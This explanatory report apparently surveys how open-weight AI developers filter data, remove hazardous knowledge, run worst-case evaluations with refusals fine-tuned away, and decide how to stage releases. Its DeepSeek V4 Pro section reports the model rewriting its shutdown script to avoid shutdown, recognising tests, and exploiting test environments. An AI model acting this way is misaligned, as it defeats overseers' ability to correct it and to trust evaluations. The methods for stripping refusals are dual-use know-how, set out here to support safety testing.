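Filtering worked much less well for gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered the model's pretraining data, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters originally built for GPT-4o. According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues found in 2025 that this filtering was ineffective.

The reused filters may have missed too much. Size could also matter, since gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights, 17 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Outsiders have trouble telling these explanations apart because, as Casper and colleagues point out, model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing power it used for the filter. A developer's announcement that it filtered its data is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and the developer needs to publish test results as well.

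Even an effective filter doesn't stop a model from using information supplied at run time. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. Their filtered models answered well when given the summary along with the question, because they could still read and reason. A model connected to a search engine can look up what its developer left out of the training data.

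Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no defence in the study withstood further training and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right document could read it without a model, which limits the extra danger. This is more reassuring for simple facts than for a long project in which the person needs someone to explain the document and work out what went wrong.

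Developers of biological models, which work with genes and proteins instead of words, also rely on filtering. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes can improve some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so it is also unknown how much protection the filter gave before fine-tuning.

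Filtering training data works best against harms that depend on precise technical knowledge found in a small share of the text, such as the biology behind weapons. Casper and colleagues find that removing a whole scientific field gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic within it.

Filtering training data works poorly against tendencies such as abusive language or readiness to help with a crime. Two earlier groups of researchers removed toxic and harmful text and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no specialist facts to be abusive, and may need some examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

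Attackers and defenders draw on the same knowledge of hacking, so a filter that removed it would also make the model less useful for finding and fixing security holes. Filtering is therefore an awkward tool against hacking, the danger that governments worry about most in open models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which explains how Thinking Machines Lab decided to release its open-weight models, still calls the removal of dangerous specialist knowledge through data or later training an "active research question".

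### Training the weights to resist change

Researchers have also tried unlearning, which means removing knowledge a model has already learned. RMU, the most common method in comparisons, changes the weights so that hazardous text produces meaningless activity inside the model, while other text produces much the same activity as before. The developer can apply it to a finished model with a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. But O'Brien and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo unlearning.

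Tamper-resistant training is meant to prepare the weights for an attack. In one such method, TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, partly because other groups had found that it was not very effective against real fine-tuning and made models less fluent. They did try teaching a model false biology, using altered versions of the hazardous papers. This had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

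A more promising approach is to suppress the knowledge during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) first filtered out medical documents, again as a harmless stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

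For a model with about a billion weights, the figure was 2.09 million tokens with suppression and 0.10 million with filtering alone. Adding RMU to filtering raised it to only 0.15 million. Suppression's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. General ability barely changed, although knowledge of biology suffered somewhat more than under filtering alone.

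But 2.09 million tokens is only about twenty books of text. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that their attacks undid every method they tested. They also do not know whether the trend continues in larger models or holds for dangerous subjects. Their result makes suppression during pretraining worth testing at scale, but a developer could not rely on it to justify releasing a dangerous model.

### Modules that developers can cut out

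Filtering fails when developers don't recognise a hazardous document. They can cope with such mistakes by using separable modules. They let the model learn the hazardous subject but steer that knowledge into a separate set of weights, which they delete before release.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some of a small model's weights for biology and trained the model on English Wikipedia. They let documents labelled as biology change only the reserved weights. When a document was clearly about something else, they switched those weights off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Documents whose subject was uncertain could change all the weights. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology documents also tend to change mainly those weights. Deleting the reserved weights then removes knowledge from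 documents that a filter would have missed.

Restoring the deleted biology took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after RMU. Filtering did about as well, at 85 million to 92 million depending on how strict it was. Modules let the model keep more of its other knowledge for the same loss of biology, but training needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

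In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a single model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can switch modules on or off to get many versions of the model from one training run. In models with up to 5 billion weights, the results closely matched those of data filtering when every document was labelled.

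The two methods diverged when Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training data. Filtering then left the model as good on the removed subjects as a normal model is after 85% of its training. With modules, the figure was 60%. Much of that 60% probably reflects general skill with language rather than knowledge of the removed subjects. The team suggests that developers could cut out the modules before an open release. However, it tested the durability of the removal with only about half a million tokens of further training, and it expects a stronger attack to recover some of what the model lost.

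Both groups built their modules in during pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add them to existing mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The team added eight new experts to each mixture-of-experts layer and trained hazardous knowledge into them and away from the old ones. They then deleted the new experts and applied RMU lightly to what remained.

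Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion weights, scored 81% on WMDP-Bio with the new experts and 32% without them. Deleting the experts lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by less than three points. The whole procedure lowered it further, from 82.4% in the original model to 77.2% in the final one, with most of the loss in biology and health. Results for cybersecurity were similar, with a smaller loss of general knowledge.

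Jin and colleagues also report that the removal lasts. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the WMDP-Bio score rose only from 32% to 43%, while the score of the model treated with RMU alone rose from 44% to 78%. But the team fine-tuned the model with the hazardous experts still attached and deleted them afterwards, so any hazardous knowledge that the training revived could collect in the experts and be deleted with them. The result shows that a developer can finish training its model without bringing the knowledge back, but it is little evidence of what a hostile downloader could do, because a downloader would start from a model without those experts. On another model, Intern-S2, the score rose to 55% even under these favourable conditions.

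### Why earlier defences looked stronger than they were

Many defences looked durable because researchers tested them too gently. O'Brien and colleagues used more examples and more training steps in their attacks than any of the ten earlier studies they compared. A defence that survives a short attack may fail against a slightly longer one, and a real attacker can keep trying different settings until something works. Glarou and Jaggi accounted for this by reporting, for each model, the attack settings that succeeded with the least text.

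A low score just after treatment is also misleading. In Jin and colleagues' tests on Google's Gemma 4, two unlearning methods brought the WMDP-Bio score down to about 29%, lower than the removable experts did. After the same ordinary fine-tuning, the scores were 77% and 61%, compared with 41% for the removable experts. Similarly, a variant of Glarou and Jaggi's method seemed to suppress medical knowledge far more strongly than the original, but nearly all the extra effect vanished within the first few steps of an attack.

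The test questions can also overstate what a model has learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scored 46%, nearly twice the rate of random guessing. A model can therefore score well above chance on a subject it has never learned, and a later rise in its score may come from getting better at multiple-choice tests rather than from relearning the subject.

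Researchers also disagree about what counts as undoing a safeguard, which makes their figures hard to compare. Filtering alone held for 0.1 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, for at least 85 million in the Wikipedia experiment, and for more than 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers after training on more papers of the same kind. A model can probably improve quickly on that measure by picking up the papers' style and vocabulary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues asked the model questions, which it needs facts to answer. Filtering's advantage over unlearning also varies. It was more than tenfold in *Deep Ignorance*, but Rathi and Radford found that document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text to undo as RMU.

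*TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis" of reproducible and realistic evaluation and offers a common set of tests, with results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of attack. Until researchers settle on such a standard, a developer should treat any published durability figure as applying only to the model, subject and attacks tested.

### What smaller projects inherit

Few developers can choose what goes into pretraining. The computing contract for the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining runs came to $476,000, for models not meant to compete with the best of their size. Most developers start from a model that somebody else trained, so they start with that model's knowledge and gaps. They can favor a base model whose developer published its filtering method and test results. If they start from a mixture-of-experts model and have the computing power, they could also try removable experts.

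The clinic team has little need for any of this. A small model that summarises notes adds almost nothing to the risk of biological weapons, and filtering out text about infectious disease might make its summaries worse. The team's main concern is that its own fine-tuning could weaken the original model's refusals. It should therefore test the model with its 100 requests for a diagnosis or treatment after the last round of training and compression, and again whenever it retrains.

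## Testing the model in the forms others could give it

The clinic team can retest its summariser after each retraining, but it will never see most of the versions that other people make. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for setting access to a model according to its abilities, describes how strangers alter a model that has passed its safety tests, and the altered copies go into use without anyone checking whether they would pass too. According to the proposal, removing a model's trained refusals takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing.

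A developer who publishes a model's weights also releases every version that others can make from them. Before publication, the developer has to do worst-case testing, which means measuring what the model could do after a capable user has modified it to cause harm.

### What refusals hide

Some models refuse the tasks used to test for dangerous abilities. The Next Web reported that Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused hacking tasks from the safety organisation SaferAI so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test. The open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks.

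Refusals protect a closed model's users and the public as long as they hold, but people who have an open model's weights can train the refusals away. A low score that comes from refusals is therefore little evidence of what people could do with an open model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it declined to answer them. After OpenAI removed the refusals and gave the model more practice in biology, the model beat the expert score of roughly 20%, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

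*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish results from before and after they add safeguards, and finds that they rarely publish both. The developer of an open model has at least five versions to consider.

| Version | Who can get it | What a test of it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer, behind its filters | Customers of the online service | How safe the service is |
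| Downloaded weights, without filters | Anyone with the hardware | How the model behaves before anyone changes it |
| Refusals trained away | People with modest skills, or anyone who downloads their derivative | Abilities that the refusals were hiding |
| Trained further for a harmful task and given tools | A skilled group with data and money | An estimate of the most the model can do |
| Fine-tuned for harmless work | Businesses, researchers and hobbyists | Safeguards lost by accident |

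### Deciding first who the misuser is

How far a developer should push the model in testing depends on who might misuse it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) finds that developers routinely describe possible misusers vaguely or not at all. It proposes describing each one by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

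How a developer should test a model depends on the skill, time and money of the people who might misuse it. A novice with a free weekend will probably download a version that somebody else has modified to stop it refusing, so the developer should test a version with its refusals removed but no further training. A funded group that includes a biologist could collect expert data and train the model on it for months. To learn what that group could achieve, the developer has to do similar training itself.

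Zhang wants developers to write these profiles before they test, much as medical researchers state in advance what a trial will measure. Otherwise a developer with an alarming result can decide afterwards that real attackers would be less capable than the ones it simulated.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss-120b shows in some detail how a developer can do worst-case testing. Wallace and colleagues imagined a misuser who had strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Their description leaves out how long the misuser would keep trying.

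The study covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks a third severe risk, AI that improves itself, but left it out of the study because OpenAI judged that gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and that fine-tuning was unlikely to bring it much closer.

The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, the team then trained the model to use a web browser, answer specialist questions, and find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions. OpenAI did not release either version.

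The team compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy treats a model as a serious new risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

**Biology.** The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and trailed it on the others. Despite the targeted practice, it was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It was generally the strongest of the open models. On further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. But when gpt-oss had neither the extra training nor the browser, another open-weight model performed at or near its level on most tests.

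Extra training in hacking made little difference to gpt-oss's cybersecurity performance. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The retrained model failed mostly because of general errors, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so more hacking practice did not fix these problems.

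OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

The comparison may have made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, because OpenAI retrained only its own model and so underestimated what rival models could do with the same retraining. OpenAI may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the team did not restore the documents it had filtered out of pretraining. Most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

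The cybersecurity result has also become a poor guide to open models in general. About a year later, Kimi K3 was getting about halfway through a long simulated network attack. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High.

### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked outside groups to criticise the method before it tested gpt-oss. One was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI added the practice with faulty protocols. METR also asked for more checks on a test of protocol errors. OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated scores on an earlier version of that test and retested every model.

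In the review, OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether to release the model. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI approval over METR's public account. METR removed one reference at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI has also not published the scores that would count as High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore examine how OpenAI tested gpt-oss but not how close the model came to the High threshold.

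METR also points out that OpenAI's study did not cover misusers who benefit from other people's spending. A legitimate biology start-up, for example, might retrain gpt-oss heavily for its own research and publish the result. Someone with little money or skill could then download a model that cost far more to adapt than they could afford. Considering only one misuser's budget can miss this case because people can use open models that others have paid to adapt.

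### The tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of its Inkling model on 15 July 2026 but held back those of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Because neither model was among the most capable available, the company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether their ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, would make a harmful ability easier to use.

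Thinking Machines Lab describes three tracks of internal tests:

- **Dangerous specialist abilities.** Staff tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings.
- **General misuse.** Staff requested harmful content directly and tested how the models behaved when they had tools.
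- **Content in many forms.** Staff paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in text, images and audio and across 17 languages. A model that refuses everything suspicious does badly on the harmless half.

On all three tracks, the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations also got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested its responses to vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested. The company says the testers found no meaningful added risk over existing open-weight models and no meaningfully weaker safeguards.

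The company also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst case. Based on all the evidence, it concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

These tests covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's gpt-oss study, and the work on vulnerable users addresses harm that can occur without a malicious expert. But matching other open models is reassuring only if those models are acceptable. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level of capability even if no single release looks like a large step.

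### DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without its safeguards

In November 2026 the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, an evaluation of the model's August version that covers hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it, but the two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

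Concordia tested the model with and without external safeguards and compared it with DeepSeek's April version, two other Chinese open-weight models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. The model could help a user find and exploit security holes but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

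In tests where the model could prevent its own shutdown, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without the safeguards and 12% with them. When testers kept adjusting their prompts to get around its refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External safeguards improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open models when its safeguards were on. But the download doesn't include those safeguards, so DeepSeek's customers and people who download it face quite different risks from nominally the same model.

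Even the unprotected results are best read as a minimum for what a misuser could get from the model. Concordia tested it through an online interface and did not retrain its weights, but a person with the weights could remove its remaining refusals. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that another outside tester, FAR.AI, had already found the model's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas.

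### How few developers test this way

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) sets four criteria for evaluation that takes account of the distinct risks of open weights. RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed the testing of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against these criteria. One family met all four, and most met none.

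Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing, before release, a version fine-tuned as an attacker might. Inkling's developer has since reported such tests too.

Chinese developers have started to do more. Stan reports that Tencent worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that on 3 December, about a week after Concordia's evaluation, DeepSeek published a policy of retesting any model without external safeguards before releasing its weights. DeepSeek will learn from this how the model behaves when people first download it, but it would also have to retrain the model to learn what they could turn it into.

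Testing a model only with its filters removed is much cheaper, and some developers may think it is enough. But a former OpenAI employee argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate the risks if they never train a version specifically for a dangerous task. The gpt-oss results give this argument mixed support. Specialised training did little to improve hacking, and most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. A developer with limited money should probably start with those two cheaper changes.

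### What a careful test can still miss

Concordia found that V4 Pro often recognised that it was being evaluated, including on a widely used test of resistance to shutdown, and therefore advises caution about those results. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, or treat the situation as a game and behave worse, so the 40% figure could be too high or too low. V4 Pro also tended to search for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, which can inflate a score.

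This affects tests of how a model chooses to behave more than tests of what it can do. Rewarding a model for solving hard tasks, as OpenAI did, makes it harder for the model to hide its ability. But a developer can't use training to measure spontaneous behaviour reliably, because the training changes the behaviour.

**Persistent attackers.** A model tested only once on each task can look harmless even if it would succeed with more tries. If a model solves a task on 1% of its tries, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or about 63% for 100 tries. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts in private, such as when searching published code for flaws. On a live network, so many failures would probably give the attacker away.

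After a model is released, people write better programs around it. These programs can keep track of a long task, divide it among several copies of the model or connect it to specialist software. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning and repeated reasoning have raised models well above their advertised abilities, and that researchers poorly understand this hidden potential in open models. A test result from release day can therefore come to understate a model's abilities even if nobody changes the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts after any material change in training data, methods, architecture, tools or form of release. Retesting gives developers current evidence for their next decision, but it can't reverse an earlier one.

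Besides fine-tuning, Casper and colleagues list other changes to a model that can weaken its safeguards, including merging it with another model, compressing it and removing some of its weights. Fine-tuning alone has so many possible settings and datasets that testing every combination would cost too much. Developers also don't yet have a dependable way to calculate how safeguards degrade as an attacker spends more time, data or effort. Thinking Machines offers funding for work on this in *Announcing Safety Research Grants*.

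A bad test result is therefore stronger evidence of danger than a good result is of safety. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A good result is still useful to a developer because it shows that certain people, with certain resources and tools, failed to get dangerous help from the model. The case for release is stronger when those people were skilled and tried hard.

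### Safeguards lost by accident

Besides weakening refusals, harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened in models that had been relatively safe when released. The person doing the training may not notice, because they are checking whether the model got better at their task.

Training for a harmless purpose can also give a model dangerous abilities. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model might get better at biological or hacking tasks from training in general science or security. A laboratory that trains a model to help with its experiments and then publishes it could therefore make misuse easier without intending any harm.

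Developers can test for accidental changes with far fewer resources than for deliberate ones, because they don't need dangerous data or weapons specialists. They fine-tune a few copies of the model on the kinds of data users are likely to have, compress one or two of them, and repeat the original safety tests. If the safeguards weaken, developers can try another training method before release or tell users which tests to repeat.

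### What a small project can do

A volunteer project can't reproduce OpenAI's study, which would require experts to write test questions, a great deal of computing and people who know how to get the most out of a model. In *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations should give meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. They discuss the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. Tse and colleagues also scale testing to a model's capability, reserving the most intensive tests and outside audits for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones.

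Some evidence suggests that smaller models need less worst-case testing. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared dangerous abilities with and without safeguards in two families of models, from half a billion to 405 billion weights. The gap between the two conditions grew with model size, so removing the safeguards from a small model increased its dangerous abilities by less. This finding applies to general language models, and a small model trained on genes or proteins could be a greater concern than its size suggests.

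The right amount of testing depends mainly on what the project adds to models that people can already download.

| What the project publishes | Reasonable tests |
|---|---|
| A published model fine-tuned for a harmless task | Refusals and errors before and after training; the same tests on a compressed copy and a further fine-tuned copy |
| A model with added training in biology, chemistry or security | Also compare its dangerous abilities with the original model's, with refusals out of the way, and ask an outside specialist to review the results |
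| A model near or above the best open ones | Worst-case testing against written misuser profiles, with outside testers |

Dombrowski and colleagues have made their toolkit freely available, which lowers the cost for projects in the second row. Those projects should keep any version without refusals private, as OpenAI did.

The fictional clinic team belongs in the first row. It mainly worries that another clinic will fine-tune the summariser on its own abbreviations and unknowingly teach it to give medical advice. The team can test for this by fine-tuning a copy on a few hundred invented notes and then giving it the same 100 requests for a diagnosis or treatment.

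If the original gives advice in none of the 100 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, because a model with that rate would pass the whole test about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). If the retrained copy gives advice in eight cases, the new training has very probably weakened the refusals, because a model with a 3% failure rate would fail eight or more cases only about 1% of the time.

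The team could then add examples of refused requests to the fine-tuning data it supplies to other clinics, train a new copy and test again. It should publish the 100 requests with the fine-tuning code, so that each clinic can run the same check on the version its nurses will use.

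## Deciding whether, when and how to release

A developer that has tested its model can sell access online, lend the model to chosen partners, give copies to people it has approved, or publish the weights for everyone. The order matters because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't withdraw them afterwards.

### Four release channels

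Online access is the easiest form of release to reverse, because the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can change or close the service. The developer can also let customers fine-tune the model there without giving them the weights. But it can't take back the answers people have already received, which they may use to train their own models.

Vetted testers are people or organisations that the developer picks, such as security firms and university groups. If they work on the developer's servers, the developer can end their access immediately. But Tse and colleagues argue that auditors of an open-weight model need its weights and internal states, because an audit has to cover direct changes to the model. Once a tester has a copy, the developer depends on that tester to guard it and delete it afterwards.

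With approved downloads, the developer checks each applicant's identity before sharing the files. A single careless or disloyal recipient can defeat this by leaking the files. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum.

With public weights, anyone can download the files without applying.

| Channel | What the developer can undo | What it can learn | What it cannot learn |
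|---|---|---|---|
| Online access | Nearly everything except answers already given | What customers ask for and how they try to get round the filters | What people could do by changing the weights |
| Vetted testers | Access to its servers, but not copies of the weights | What skilled people can achieve, including with altered weights if they have them | What a hostile group would try over many months |
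| Approved downloads | Future downloads | How the model behaves after other people's fine-tuning and on their hardware | What people who would never apply might do |
| Public weights | Almost nothing | What appears in public derivatives, research and incident reports | Most private use |

Developers don't have to use the channels in this order. They often begin with a few vetted testers, because a small group can do less damage, and open the online service later.

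### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually and checks the evidence before each step. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that was powerful for its time. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only a version with 124 million weights. It then released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, it worked with outside researchers to study misuse and ways to detect generated text. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

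The delay gave researchers time, but it didn't stop others from releasing the technology. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model. Another weakness of OpenAI's method was that people who study a small model can't be sure what a model twelve times larger will do.

Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 by audience instead of size. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and at first gave it only to trusted partners (ChinaTechNews, *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). Two universities and several Chinese security firms helped test it and found 2,436 verified security flaws in 269 software projects (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). More than 1,000 of the flaws posed a medium or high risk, and some were in Android, Windows and macOS.

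Z.ai then opened online access more widely, and on 28 August it published the weights. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's hacking skills. A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

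The partners showed that GLM-5.3 could find real flaws in important software, and they found many of those flaws before the public had the model. But maintainers still had to write fixes and users had to install them, and two weeks is a short time for both. From 28 August, attackers could use the same model to search for the same flaws.

Z.ai also learned little from the earlier stages about how people would modify the model. Its systems for screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work protected only the online service, and people who downloaded the weights could remove the trained refusals.

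The fictional clinic team could release its summariser in stages to catch mistakes. Before publishing the model, it could run it in one clinic for 25 working days while nurses kept checking the full notes. At 40 patients a day, the trial would produce 1,000 summaries. A fault that affects one summary in 300 has about a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 summaries, compared with 63% in a test of 300. The team would still learn little about clinics whose staff use other abbreviations.

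A release stage is a real check only if some result would make the developer stop. The clinic team might decide beforehand to return the model to training if an omitted allergy leads to harm for one patient, or if nurses catch three such omissions in time. Without such a limit, the team will be tempted to explain away whatever it finds, because by then it will have promised the model to other clinics.

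### Marginal risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights publicly needs to estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If people can already download a model that writes convincing scam emails, a second model that writes them equally well adds almost no risk. To estimate marginal risk, the developer runs the same tests on its own model and on the alternatives. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

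An estimate of how much risk a release adds depends on which alternatives the developer compares the model with. A closed model with the same test score isn't as useful to a criminal as an open one, because its provider can filter requests and ban customers. Releasing an open model of equal ability removes those obstacles, so it can add risk even if closed models have had that ability for months.

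Test scores also don't reflect differences in cost and convenience. A model that scores slightly below the best open model but runs on a laptop could give many more people a harmful ability.

The most serious objection to judging releases by marginal risk, raised by Wallace and colleagues in their gpt-oss study, is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best open model scores 10 on a test of dangerous ability, and every developer allows itself to exceed the last release by 3 points. After five releases, people can download a model that scores 10 + 5 × 3 = 25, two and a half times the original score.

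Now suppose serious harm becomes possible at 20. The first three releases reach 13, 16 and 19. The fourth reaches 22, making serious harm possible, although its developer can truthfully say it added no more than each earlier release did.

A developer could add a fixed limit. If it refused to publish anything above 20, it would stop at the fourth release, however small the step. But it is hard to tell when a model has reached that limit, because no existing test score marks the point at which a model makes a disaster likely.

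Developers can also keep a running total of the risk added across releases. DeepSeek's December policy requires its evaluators to record both a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to a risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the trend across releases and decide whether to change the threshold. A running total shows the rise from 10 to 25, but developers still have to decide when to stop.

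Some risk may also fall as defences improve. In the same example, suppose hospitals, software maintainers and others strengthen their systems enough to raise the safe limit by 1 point after each release. The fifth release then just reaches the limit, at 25. If they raise it by 2 points each time, the open level doesn't reach it until the tenth release. This reply depends on good evidence that defences are improving, and a developer that wants to publish has a reason to be optimistic about that.

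None of these replies works well if only some developers adopt them. Suppose the fourth developer holds back its model because it scores 22, and a less careful rival publishes one with the same score. The marginal risk of the fourth developer's model then falls to almost nothing, so the developer can justify publishing it too. The limit has delayed the release by a few months, which lost the developer some business but gave everyone else time to prepare.

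### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek had told users that it publicly released all its model weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. On 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page summary of a policy under which it could withhold some weights.

DeepSeek assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model approved for online access needs separate approval before DeepSeek releases its weights. For each risk, the company compares the new model with the strongest open-weight models and with leading closed models, then assigns a level. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the levels are separate because a model with a modest overall ranking could still be unusually dangerous in one area.

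| Level in a risk area | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A red-line analysis, protective measures and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, an internal record of that margin and committee approval |

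In *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the reporter 程 (2026) lists three conditions for releasing a model at L2. DeepSeek must put safeguards in place, giving priority to those that still work after release. It must test the model without the filters that protect its online service, and consider releasing it in stages. Its AI ethics committee must also explicitly approve the release.

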